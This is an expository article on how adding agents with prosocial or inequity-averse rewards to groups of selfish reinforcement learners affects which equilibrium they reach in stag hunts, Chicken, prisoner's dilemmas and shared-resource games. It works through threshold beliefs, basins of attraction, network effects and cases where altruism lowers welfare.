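# Adding Agents with Prosocial Rewards to Groups of Selfish Learners: Effects on Which Equilibrium a Group Reaches

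## Stag hunts, shared resources and agents with altered rewards

A stag hunt is a game in which everyone does best if all players cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than one who plays safe. The game models joint projects, such as rowing a boat or reforming a constitution, where doubt about whether others will cooperate is a bigger obstacle than any conflict of interest.

Computer programs that learn by trial and error face the same problem. A selfish learner, meaning an agent that learns only from its own payoff, does better to play safe while its partners are unreliable, but playing safe makes it an unreliable partner too. One proposed remedy is to keep the game the same and use some prosocial-reward agents, whose training reward also depends on other agents' payoffs. It is an open question how many such agents a group needs and how heavily each must weigh the others'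 payoffs. Much also depends on how the selfish learners respond, since they may copy the prosocial agents or exploit them.

### Hunting and foraging

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. As Skyrms (2001) retells it in *The Stag Hunt*, hunters after a deer all know they must keep to their posts, but one who sees a hare run past will leave to chase it. Rousseau gave no values for the deer and the hare, and later writers have supplied their own. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, replaced the hare with mushrooms and let the stag gore anyone who hunts it alone. Suppose that a joint hunt gives each player a payoff of 2, foraging gives 1 whatever the partner does, and hunting alone gives −2. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

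| | Player 2 hunts | Player 2 forages |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| Player 1 forages | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

If both players hunt, one who switched to foraging would drop from 2 to 1. If both forage, one who switched to hunting would drop from 1 to −2. Both outcomes are therefore stable. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium: no player can gain by changing their own action while the others keep theirs. (A further equilibrium exists on paper, in which each player hunts with probability 3/4. The smallest shift in either player's expectations tips the pair away from it, so Peysakhovich and Lerer ignore it.)

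Joint hunting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the stable outcome that gives every player the most. Joint foraging is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, this is the stable outcome whose action earns more on average when the partner is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, hunting earns 0 on average and foraging earns 1. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, give an equivalent test. For each equilibrium, it multiplies together the amounts each player would lose by being the only one to switch actions, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The product is 3 × 3 = 9 for joint foraging and 1 × 1 = 1 for joint hunting.

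John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined both notions, ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance. Van Damme and Carlsson were less sure that sensible players would do the same. They describe a bet that pays you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting is the better equilibrium for both players, but they think many people would hesitate, even if the two could talk beforehand.

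The hesitation has a number attached to it. The threshold belief, written p*, is the lowest probability of a cooperating partner at which an agent prefers to cooperate. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting is worth 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2, and foraging is worth 1, so p* is 3/4. For the bet it is 9/10. Foraging is risk-dominant whenever p* lies above 1/2. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper states this test the wrong way round.)

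### Where learning leads

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought high rewards. It learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. With several agents, the simplest arrangement is independent learning, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) describe in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* as a kind of bounded rationality. Each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings and doesn't reason about what they are learning. If its partner starts to forage more often, the agent finds only that hunting brings less reward than it used to.

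Peysakhovich and Lerer explain the consequences with a simplified model in which each agent holds a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt. The agent plays a best response, the action with the highest expected reward given that belief, and then moves the belief towards what the partner did. If both agents start above p*, they hunt, which raises their beliefs, so they keep hunting permanently. If both start below p*, they forage permanently. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule.

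An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. If p* = 3/4 and the two starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pair is certain to end up hunting in 1/16 of cases and foraging in 9/16, and could go either way in the other 6/16. The −2 for hunting alone accounts for much of this difference, although no player receives it in either equilibrium. Reinforcement learners usually hold no explicit beliefs, only estimates or habits built up from past rewards, but the same payoffs push them in the same directions. Populations that imitate their most successful members also tend towards the risk-dominant outcome in the long run.

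### Fear and greed

Players may withhold cooperation out of greed as well as fear of being let down. To compare games, Leibo and colleagues use a standard set of letters for the payoffs. R is the reward when both players cooperate, and P is the payoff when both defect (fail to cooperate). When only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T, for temptation. A game is a social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, if 2R exceeds T + S (so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other), and if players have at least one of two motives to defect. Greed is present when T exceeds R, because defecting against a cooperator then yields more than cooperating. Fear is present when P exceeds S, because cooperating with a defector then yields less than defecting too. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same conditions.

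Greed and fear can also be quantified. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines greed as T − R and fear as P − S, and uses the words only for these payoff differences, not for feelings. The last three rows below use the payoffs in Leibo and colleagues' tables.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and foraging, as above | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
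| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a stag hunt, the only motive to defect is fear that the partner will defect. In Chicken, the only motive is greed, the gain from defecting against a cooperator. Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A player facing a defector does better to give way and get 1 than to crash and get 0, so the stable outcomes have one cooperator and one defector. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, so defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

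When a group includes some dependable cooperators, the sign of the greed column matters most. A selfish learner paired with a dependable cooperator earns most by cooperating in a stag hunt, and most by defecting in Chicken or the prisoner's dilemma. Self-interest can therefore spread cooperation in a stag hunt once cooperation is common enough, but works against it in the other two games. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) makes much the same distinction. Some better outcomes are self-enforcing once people confidently expect them, and the danger is getting trapped at the worse of two equilibria. Others need coercion, a binding contract or some way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's.

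Some stag hunts are harder than others. In a stag hunt, the threshold p* equals fear divided by the sum of fear and R − T, the amount by which joint hunting beats foraging next to a hunter. Skyrms's version, with 4 for a shared deer, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting deer alone, has a p* of 3/4, the same as the hunting-and-foraging table despite the different payoffs. The threshold is 1/2 in the stag hunt of Leibo and colleagues and in the one in *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), which sets R = 3, T = 1, P = 0 and S = −2. At 1/2, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. A result from a stag hunt with p* = 1/2 may not hold in one with p* = 3/4.

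A prisoner's dilemma can also become a stag hunt when players meet repeatedly. Skyrms gives an example in which players get 3 each for mutual cooperation and 2 each for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. After each round there is a 0.6 chance of another. Players either always defect or use a trigger strategy, which cooperates until the partner defects and defects from then on. Two trigger players expect a total of 7.5 each, while a defector who meets a trigger player expects 7. Two defectors expect 5 each, while a trigger player who meets a defector expects 4. The repeated game is therefore a stag hunt, in which the trigger strategy does better when the chance of meeting another trigger player is above 2/3. An environment that looks like a prisoner's dilemma move by move may likewise be a stag hunt between whole policies, provided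 that the policies can react to what a partner has done.

### Larger groups and shared resources

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so Schelling replaced it with two curves that plot a player's payoff against the number of other players who cooperate. One curve shows the payoff for cooperating, and the other shows the payoff for defecting.

In this example, five agents play the hunting-and-foraging game simultaneously, each using the same action against all four others and receiving the average payoff. The first two rows of this table give the points of their Schelling diagram. The last row is for a version of the game in which the hunt fails unless all five join.

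| Other players who hunt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a forager | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff to a hunter, averaged over partners | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Payoff to a hunter if all five must join | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

Under averaging, the reward curves for hunting and foraging meet when three other players hunt. A selfish player forages if fewer than three others hunt and hunts if all four do. If the hunt needs all five players, a single forager makes hunting a mistake for everyone else. Skyrms finds the same idea in David Hume, who observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people cannot. Risk dominance also becomes less settled in larger groups. Van Damme and Carlsson compared several theories of which equilibrium players should choose and found that they all agree for two players but generally differ for three or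 more.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses such diagrams to identify two motives for defecting. Players have the fear motive if defecting yields a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate, and the greed motive if it does so when many others cooperate. A many-player prisoner's dilemma has both motives, because defecting yields more however many others cooperate. In a many-player Chicken, cooperating yields more when few others cooperate and defecting yields more when many do, which is the reverse of a stag hunt. The group settles near the point where the two curves cross, with some members cooperating and the rest defecting. Adding a permanent cooperator to such a group may only lead a selfish member to switch to defecting.

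Two kinds of group game recur in this field. In a common-pool dilemma, each player gains by taking from a shared resource that collapses if all take too much. In a public-goods dilemma, each player must make a personal sacrifice to supply something that all enjoy. Hughes and colleagues built a small video game for each, in which five players earn 1 point per apple. In Harvest, the common-pool game, apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby. The chance of regrowth per time step is 5% with three or more apples close by, 0.5% with one, and zero with none, so a patch stripped bare never recovers within that episode. In Cleanup, the public-goods game, waste builds up in a river and stops apples from growing in a separate field. Someone has to leave the field to clean the river, and earns nothing while doing so. Players in both games can also fine one another, which takes 1 point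 from the player who imposes the fine and 50 from the player who receives it.

Public-goods games usually contain greed, though the rules can remove it. Van Damme and Carlsson point out that such a game can become a stag hunt if non-contributors can be excluded from the benefit, contributions are not refunded, and the good is provided only when enough people contribute.

### Rewards that count other agents' payoffs

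Researchers have altered agents' rewards in several ways, and the differences matter more than the shared label "prosocial" suggests. The simplest is the prosociality weight α of Peysakhovich and Lerer:

reward = (1 − α) × own payoff + α × partner's payoff

The parameter α sets how much weight the agent gives its partner's payoff relative to its own. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 both payoffs count equally, and at 1 only the partner's payoff counts. In a stag hunt, a higher α lowers the threshold belief, which is how likely the agent must think its partner is to hunt stag before it will do the same. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against going above 0.5. Up to that point, an agent gives up some of its own payoff only if the partner gains at least as much, whereas close to 1 it may accept a large loss for a small gain to the partner. In bigger groups, the designer must choose whether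 the agent's reward includes the average of everyone's payoffs or the sum. With the sum, the others' payoffs outweigh the agent's own as the group grows.

Inequity aversion works on differences between payoffs. Economists built it to explain human behaviour: Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike earning less than others and also, more weakly, dislike earning more. For player i among n players, with payoffs r,

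rewardᵢ = rᵢ − a/(n − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − b/(n − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over all other players j. The coefficient a measures envy, the penalty when others earn more, and b measures guilt, the penalty when others earn less. (Hughes and colleagues write α and β for these.) Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is no larger than a and lies between 0 and 1. A player who is ahead and has b = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it to the player behind. At b = 1 the player would throw a dollar away just to narrow the gap, which they find implausible. Envy has no such ceiling. A player who is behind and has a = 4 would pay one dollar to destroy 1.25 dollars of the other's money.

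An envious agent's reward depends on others' payoffs, but it can rise when they lose. In the hunting-and-foraging game, players who make the same choice earn the same payoff, so neither guilt nor envy changes their rewards. Guilt cuts the reward for foraging beside a lone hunter from 1 to 1 − 3b. Envy cuts the lone hunter's reward from −2 to −2 − 3a, which makes hunting even riskier. In games with fines, envy also gives an agent a motive to punish those who take too much.

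Fehr and Schmidt also showed in theory that the mix of players can matter more than how strongly any of them cares about equality. Under certain conditions, one selfish player leads everyone else to contribute nothing to a public good, however inequity-averse they are, but under other conditions a few inequity-averse players give a selfish majority reason to contribute. Fehr and Charness (2024) survey the large later literature on such preferences.

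Players in a video game collect apples at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues apply the formula to fading running totals. At each time step, an agent's total shrinks by a fixed proportion, and then whatever it has just earned is added. Every agent must be able to see everyone's total. Demir and colleagues object to comparing raw totals when agents start from unequal positions. In their example, a prisoner's dilemma, one prisoner's earlier conviction adds five years to each sentence that prisoner could receive. That prisoner's best outcome is five years and the other's worst is three, so the formula gives a large inequity even when both cooperate. They therefore rescale each agent's total to that agent's own range before comparing.

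Social value orientation, or SVO, comes from social psychology and describes a preference as an angle. Selfishness sits at 0°, equal concern at 45° and altruism at 90°. Two different reward formulas go by this name. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use a target angle:

reward = own payoff − w × |target angle − actual angle|

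The actual angle is the arctangent of the others' mean payoff divided by the agent's own, and w sets the size of the penalty. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a weighted sum instead:

reward = own payoff × cos θ + others' mean payoff × sin θ

With two players, the weighted sum with angle θ is equivalent to using a prosociality weight α, apart from overall scale, when tan θ = α/(1 − α). For example, θ = 45° corresponds to α = 0.5.

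The two formulas can give an agent different rewards at the same angle. At 45°, the weighted sum is about 2.8 both for an outcome that gives the agent 2 and the others 2 on average, and for one that gives the agent 1 and the others 3 on average. The target-angle formula gives 2 for the equal split and less than 1 for the unequal one, because it penalises any departure from equality, much as inequity aversion does. At 90°, the weighted sum ignores the agent's own payoff, while the target-angle formula keeps it in full and subtracts a penalty. An "altruistic" agent in McKee and colleagues' sense therefore still learns to collect apples for itself, while one in Madhushani and colleagues' sense has no direct reason to. At 0°, the weighted sum is just the agent's own payoff, but the target-angle formula with w above zero penalises the agent whenever the others earn anything, so the agent is slightly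 competitive and not strictly a selfish learner.

### Learning agents and fixed cooperators

Under any of these formulas, an agent with a prosocial reward still learns which action to take, and it can settle on the safe one like any other agent. With α = 0.5, for example, hunting alone is worth −0.5 to the agent, the average of −2 and 1, while joint foraging is still worth 1, so the agent forages if it expects its partner to forage.

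An unconditional cooperator always cooperates and learns nothing, whereas an agent with prosocial rewards still learns how to behave. Older work on networks asks which members to "seed" with a behaviour so that it spreads. Peysakhovich and Lerer instead ask which members to make prosocial, and leave the agents to learn the behaviour themselves. A frozen agent is an intermediate case. Madhushani and colleagues train agents with various SVO angles, stop their learning, and then train a selfish newcomer against them. A frozen agent's policy no longer changes, but it may still respond to what a partner does, so the agent need not cooperate unconditionally.

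The number of altered agents and the strength of the alteration are also separate quantities. The seeded share is the fraction of the population made up of prosocial-reward agents or unconditional cooperators. A group of one agent with α = 1 and four selfish learners has a seeded share of 20%. A group of five agents with α = 0.2 has a seeded share of 100%, but the same average weight on others' payoffs, 0.2. With unconditional cooperators, the designer can vary only the share, because they have no reward to adjust.

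## Mathematical analysis: how a changed reward moves the threshold for cooperating

A prosocial reward changes how an agent ranks a game's outcomes without changing the game's payoffs. In a stag hunt, the reward affects the agent's choice only through the threshold belief p*, and simple algebra gives the shift in p* for a given α.

### The threshold belief

Peysakhovich and Lerer write h for the payoff from a joint hunt, g for hunting alone, c for foraging while the partner hunts, and m for joint foraging. Their definition of a generalised stag hunt is h > c ≥ m > g. Take an agent with prosociality weight α that expects its partner to hunt with probability p. If the agent hunts alone, it gets g and its partner gets c, so the outcome is worth (1 − α)g + αc to the agent. If it forages beside a hunter, the payoffs swap and the outcome is worth (1 − α)c + αg. When both do the same thing they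 earn the same, so α makes no difference. The expected rewards are

hunting: p × h + (1 − p) × [(1 − α)g + αc]

foraging: p × [(1 − α)c + αg] + (1 − p) × m

and they are equal when p is

p*(α) = (m − (1 − α)g − αc) / (h + m − c − g)

With h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −2, the denominator is 4. For a selfish agent the numerator is 1 + 2 = 3, so p* is 0.75. At α = 0.5 the numerator is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p* falls to 0.375.

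The weight α changes both the loss from hunting alone and the loss from deserting a hunter. A selfish agent that hunts alone loses 3 compared with joint foraging. At α = 0.5 it loses only 1.5, because half of its reward now comes from a partner who is safely picking mushrooms. A selfish agent that deserts a hunter loses 1, but at α = 0.5 it loses 2.5, because it now shares in the other's injury. The first loss falls by as much as the second rises, so their sum stays the same and α drops out of the denominator.

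The amount that moves across is α(c − g), where c − g is the difference between what the forager and the lone hunter earn when their choices clash. Without this difference, a prosocial reward does not move the threshold. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, analyse a game without this difference, in which players choose between two norms, A and B. A player who follows A earns a for every other player who follows A, and a player who follows B earns b for every other player who follows B, where a is larger than b. In a mismatched pair both players earn 0, so p* stays at b/(a + b) for every α. If everyone else follows B, a player who switches to A earns nothing and deprives each of the others of b, so even a strongly altruistic player stays with B.

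Alger and Weibull find that a different motive does work here. Their "moralists" put some weight on the payoff they would get if the others acted as they do, and once that weight exceeds b/a, they switch to A even if no one else does. If a is four times b, selfish players follow as soon as a fifth of the others have switched, so a population in which 20% are moralists with weights above b/a can end up entirely on the better norm. A single moralist in a large selfish group fails to coordinate with anyone.

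In the stag hunt, p* reaches 0 at α = (m − g)/(c − g), and from that point hunting is the best choice whatever the agent believes. The table applies both formulas to the stag hunts introduced so far.

| Stag hunt | h | g | c | m | p* at α = 0 | p* at α = 0.5 | α at which p* reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and foraging | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Skyrms | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1 |
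| *Deterministic dynamics* | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.67 |
| Leibo and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | below 0 | 0.33 |

In the top two rows c equals m, so a forager earns the same whatever its partner does. Hunting alone therefore lowers the hunter's payoff without raising the forager's. An agent with any α below 1, including 0.5, forages if it is sure its partner will forage, and at α = 1 it is indifferent. In the stag hunt of Leibo and colleagues, a lone hunter raises the forager's payoff from 1 to 3, and an agent with α = 0.5 hunts whatever it expects its partner to do. An experiment on that game could make prosocial agents look like unconditional cooperators, which they wouldn't be in the hunting-and-foraging game.

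### From thresholds to basins of attraction

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any generalised stag hunt, the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows as either player's α rises. They also prove that at some level of α, above 0 and no higher than 1, joint hunting becomes the only stable outcome, even if only one of the two players has reached that level. They first show that the altered rewards create no new stable outcomes. Joint hunting stays an equilibrium because it is the best outcome for both players, and a forager paired with a hunter always does better by switching to hunting. Joint foraging may stop being an equilibrium if c is larger than m. The rest follows from the formula for p*, which falls steadily as α rises.

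When c = m, the level of α required by the second part of the theorem is 1, so for an agent with α = 0.5 the theorem guarantees only a larger basin.

A corollary extends the result to two-player games with any number of actions, provided that the only equilibria without randomising are those in which both players choose the same action, and that every pair of actions forms a generalised stag hunt. An example is a joint project in which each player chooses an effort level, pays 1 per unit of effort and receives A times the lower of the two levels, with A above 1. Between any two levels, a player prefers the higher one if the partner chooses it with probability above (1 − α)/A. A larger multiplier and a more prosocial reward both lower this threshold, but a player with α below 1 will still choose the lower level if the partner is certain to do so.

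The table below shows how much larger the basin gets when the belief model described earlier is applied to the hunting-and-foraging payoffs, with starting beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last column is also based on a learning rule in which, each round, both agents close the same small fraction of the gap between their belief and what their partner just did.

| Pair | Certain to hunt | Certain to forage | Depends on the learning rule | Ends up hunting under the equal-speed rule |
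|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% | 8% |
| One with α = 0.5 | 16% | 28% | 56% | 31% |
| Both with α = 0.5 | 39% | 14% | 47% | 78% |

Making one agent prosocial halves the region of starting beliefs from which the pair is certain to end up foraging. In most of the half that is removed, the outcome depends on which agent crosses its threshold first. Typically, the prosocial agent starts out hunting and the selfish one foraging, and each gradually learns to favor the other's action. If both agents start with a belief of exactly 0.5, the prosocial agent switches first under the equal-speed rule, and the pair forages. The pair could hunt instead if the prosocial agent adjusted more slowly or its partner learned faster.

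### Groups and networks

With several partners, the threshold applies to the share of them who hunt, so in the five-agent game a selfish agent does equally well hunting or foraging when three of its four partners hunt. Three unconditional cooperators bring the two selfish members exactly to that point. Only two agents that always forage are needed to break up a hunt, because each of the other three then has at most two hunting partners and does better by foraging.

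The designer's choice between averaging and adding up the others' payoffs now matters a good deal for an agent with a prosocial reward. At α = 0.5, an agent that counts the other four agents' total payoff needs two hunters, consistent with the two-player threshold of 0.375. An agent that counts their mean payoff needs three, as a selfish agent does, but at three it strictly prefers to hunt, while the selfish agent does not. Taking the mean dilutes the agent's influence twice. Each partner's payoff depends on four encounters, only one of them with this agent, and the reward then divides the benefit to the hunters by four again.

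A star network has one agent in the centre and four at the edge, whose only partner is the centre. Hunting is an edge agent's best response whenever the centre hunts, so a single unconditional cooperator in the centre, a seeded share of 20%, makes hunting the best response for all the others. The same agent at the edge would leave a selfish centre two hunters short of breaking even. A prosocial reward also has most effect in the centre, because each edge agent's whole payoff depends on what the centre does. With α = 0.5, the centre needs two hunters at the edge instead of three, even if its reward counts only the mean. It can still settle on foraging if fewer than two edge agents hunt.

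The hardest case is a hunt that fails unless all five agents take part. A selfish agent then needs a probability of 0.75 that all four others will hunt. If they act independently, each must hunt with probability 0.93. At α = 0.5 the required joint probability halves to 0.375, but each must still hunt with probability 0.78.

These figures suggest what untrained agents will do if they start by acting at random, and so hunt about half the time. In a pair, 50% is below the selfish threshold and above the prosocial one, so two prosocial agents lean towards hunting from the start. In the five-agent group, prosocial agents that count the mean need 60% of their partners to hunt, so they lean towards foraging even if all five are prosocial. Where all five must join, four random partners all hunt only 6% of the time, far below the 37.5% threshold. In the star, a prosocial centre leans towards hunting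 while selfish edge agents lean towards foraging, so the outcome is uncertain. Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulations of pairs, networks and weakest-link groups broadly follow this ordering.

### The same cooperators in three games

In the examples so far, hunters have encouraged more hunting. Whether cooperators encourage more cooperation depends on the game. Madhushani and colleagues use the payoffs below, in the R, S, T and P notation from earlier. If a share x of an agent's partners cooperate, cooperating earns Rx + S(1 − x) on average and defecting earns Tx + P(1 − x). The last two columns compare these averages for a selfish learner and for an agent with α = 0.5.

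| Game | R | S | T | P | A selfish agent cooperates if | An agent with α = 0.5 cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | at least half of its partners do | at least a quarter do |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | at most half do | at most seven-eighths do |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | never | always |

The table shows the percentage of the whole population that ends up cooperating when unconditional cooperators are added to a large population whose selfish members play best responses. Everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In the stag hunt, the selfish agents start by playing safe.

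| Seeded share | 0% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0 | 25 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Chicken | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 25 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

In Chicken, half of an entirely selfish population cooperates. Each seeded cooperator makes defecting a little more attractive, and one selfish agent stops cooperating in response. Total cooperation therefore stays at half until the seeded share reaches 50%, and everyone still earns 2.5 on average. Beyond 50%, no selfish cooperators remain to be displaced, so extra seeding raises cooperation, and selfish agents collect most of the benefit. At 80%, cooperators earn 2.8 and selfish agents earn 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents were never cooperating, and seeding does not change their behaviour.

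Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, call actions strategic complements if more of an action by one person gives others an incentive to do more of it, and strategic substitutes if it gives them an incentive to do less. Prices set by competing firms are often complements, since one firm's price cut gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. In a two-action game, actions are complements if R + P − S − T, the denominator of p*, is positive, and substitutes if it is negative. It is 4 in the stag hunt, −4 in Chicken and −1 in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever others do and its advantage grows slightly as they cooperate more.

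The distinction determines which members of a mixed population have the most influence. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, studied economies where some people form sophisticated expectations and others naive ones. They found that naive people have a disproportionate effect when actions are complements, because sophisticated people have reason to partly follow them, which magnifies whatever the naive do. Unconditional cooperators are naive in much this sense, since they ignore what their partners are doing. In *The Role of Altruism in Economic Interaction*, Haltiwanger and Waldman asked the same question about mixtures of altruists and egoists, using the prisoner's dilemma, pollution and blood donation as cases.

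Camerer and Fehr (2006) argue in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* that a minority who care about others can produce a cooperative outcome if their behaviour gives the selfish majority an incentive to cooperate, and that a selfish minority can wreck cooperation if it gives the majority a reason to copy it. Both outcomes are possible in the five-agent hunt, but with p* = 0.75 it is easier for a minority to wreck cooperation than to produce it.

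In the prisoner's dilemma, an α of 0.5 guarantees that a prosocial agent cooperates, but no selfish agent will follow. In the stag hunt, selfish agents would follow, but prosocial agents with the same α hunt only once a quarter of their partners do.

### How much altruism makes cooperation stable

Researchers have also calculated how heavily players must weigh each other's payoffs before mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Much of this work leaves the agent's own payoff at full weight and adds λ times the partner's. Apart from scale, this is the same reward as α = λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 corresponds to α = 0.5. Alger and Weibull show that mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium between equally altruistic players if λ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is the defector's gain divided by the victim's loss. For Skyrms's payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is λ = 1/2,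 or α = 1/3.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace each payoff with its logarithm, so that proportional gains and losses count instead of absolute ones. The required weight is then

λ = (log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

if T exceeds R, and 0 otherwise. With Skyrms's numbers this comes to 0.26, about half the ordinary figure. The defector's gain from 3 to 4 is a rise of a third, while the victim's fall from 3 to 1 is a loss of two-thirds, and the logarithm stretches that difference. P does not appear in the formula, so a game of Chicken with the same R, S and T has the same requirement.

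The result holds only if every payoff is positive and T × S is no larger than R². Madhushani and colleagues' payoff tables fall outside these limits. Their prisoner's dilemma has S = 0, and zero has no logarithm. In their Chicken game, T × S is 10 and R² is 9, and the required weight is above 1 on either scale. Two players who take turns exploiting each other in that game earn 3.5 on average, more than the 3 from steady cooperation, so even an agent that counts both payoffs equally prefers to defect against a cooperator.

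For the stag hunt, Xu and colleagues get a required weight of 0. This is correct because joint hunting is already an equilibrium, but it doesn't show whether learners will reach that equilibrium. The formula also assumes that both players have the same weight. In a prisoner's dilemma between one altruist and one selfish learner, mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, however much the altruist cares about the other player's reward.

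Smaller amounts of altruism can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a different game, and which game depends on whether greed (T − R) or fear (P − S) is larger. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) also uses this distinction. Alger and Weibull give an example of each case, both with T = 10 and S = 0. If R = 8 and P = 4, fear is larger. An altruist with λ between 1/4 and 2/3 then cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, so two such altruists face a stag hunt. If R = 6 and P = 2, greed is larger, and an altruist in the same range defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, as in Chicken.

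When the game is repeated, the Chicken case can make cooperation harder to sustain. Two selfish players with those payoffs can sustain cooperation with a trigger strategy if they value the next round at least half as much as the present one. Two altruists with λ between 1/4 and 2/3 can't, however patient they are. They are still tempted to exploit a cooperator, but they care too much about each other to carry out the punishment that would deter it. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* similarly shows that even in a symmetric two-player game with a single symmetric equilibrium, both players may earn more if they are selfish than if they care mildly about each other.

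Altruism can also lower welfare in mixed populations. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, study a large population divided between selfish agents and altruists who choose whichever action would raise average welfare. The altruists' threshold equals p* at α = 0.5. Hill et al. prove that altruists can make the outcome worse only if there are enough of them and average welfare is a convex (upward-curving) function of the share who cooperate. Welfare is convex when R + P exceeds S + T, which is also the condition for actions to be complements.

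Their example is a prisoner's dilemma with R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20. Selfish agents always defect, and earn 20 if everyone is selfish. Altruists cooperate if more than 47% of the population does. Once altruists exceed that share, there is an equilibrium in which exactly 47% cooperate, and average welfare is 20% lower than if everyone were selfish. This equilibrium is unstable, and learning would probably push the population away from it, but altruists can lower welfare without it. If 60% of the population are altruists and all of them cooperate, none has a reason to stop, and the average payoff is about 16.3. When all altruists cooperate, they need to make up more than 94% of the population for the average payoff to be higher than under universal defection.

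Every stag hunt satisfies the convexity condition, so the same arithmetic applies. If 40% of agents in Madhushani and colleagues' stag hunt have α = 0.5 and all hunt, and the other 60% are selfish, the share of hunters is above the prosocial agents' threshold of 25% but below the selfish agents' threshold of 50%. The prosocial agents therefore keep hunting and the selfish ones forage. Hunters earn 1.6 and foragers 2, an average of 1.84, whereas everyone would earn 2 if all foraged. A group with too few prosocial agents to get the rest to cooperate can therefore be worse off than a group with none.

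### Exploration, noise and long action sequences

These calculations assume that agents make a single choice with known payoffs, but a reinforcement learner must first discover the joint hunt. If two agents each independently make the right move by chance once in a hundred steps, they make it together once in ten thousand steps. α does not change that rate until the agents have something to learn from.

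Agents keep experimenting after they have learned to hunt, which makes them less reliable partners. Suppose an agent picks an action at random in some fraction of rounds, and half of those random picks are foraging. With one partner and p* = 0.75, hunting remains the better choice if the partner experiments in fewer than half of all rounds. If all five agents must hunt, the limit is about 14% of rounds for selfish agents and 43% for agents with α = 0.5. A prosocial reward therefore makes hunting more robust to other agents' random actions, as well as to their initial doubts.

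The reward can itself add noise. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that in many environments an agent's actions only weakly influence what others earn. The others' payoffs then vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour, and including them in its reward may slow learning. This possible slowdown does not appear in p*, which is calculated from expected rewards.

Four payoffs can't capture two of the things that affect which equilibrium agents reach in a video game. "Hunting" in such a game is a long sequence of moves, and an agent may be good at the first half and bad at the second. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the equilibrium depends partly on the payoffs of policies that no agent ends up using, including the clumsy ones agents pass through early in training. It also depends on the design of the neural network, which makes some policies easier to learn than others.

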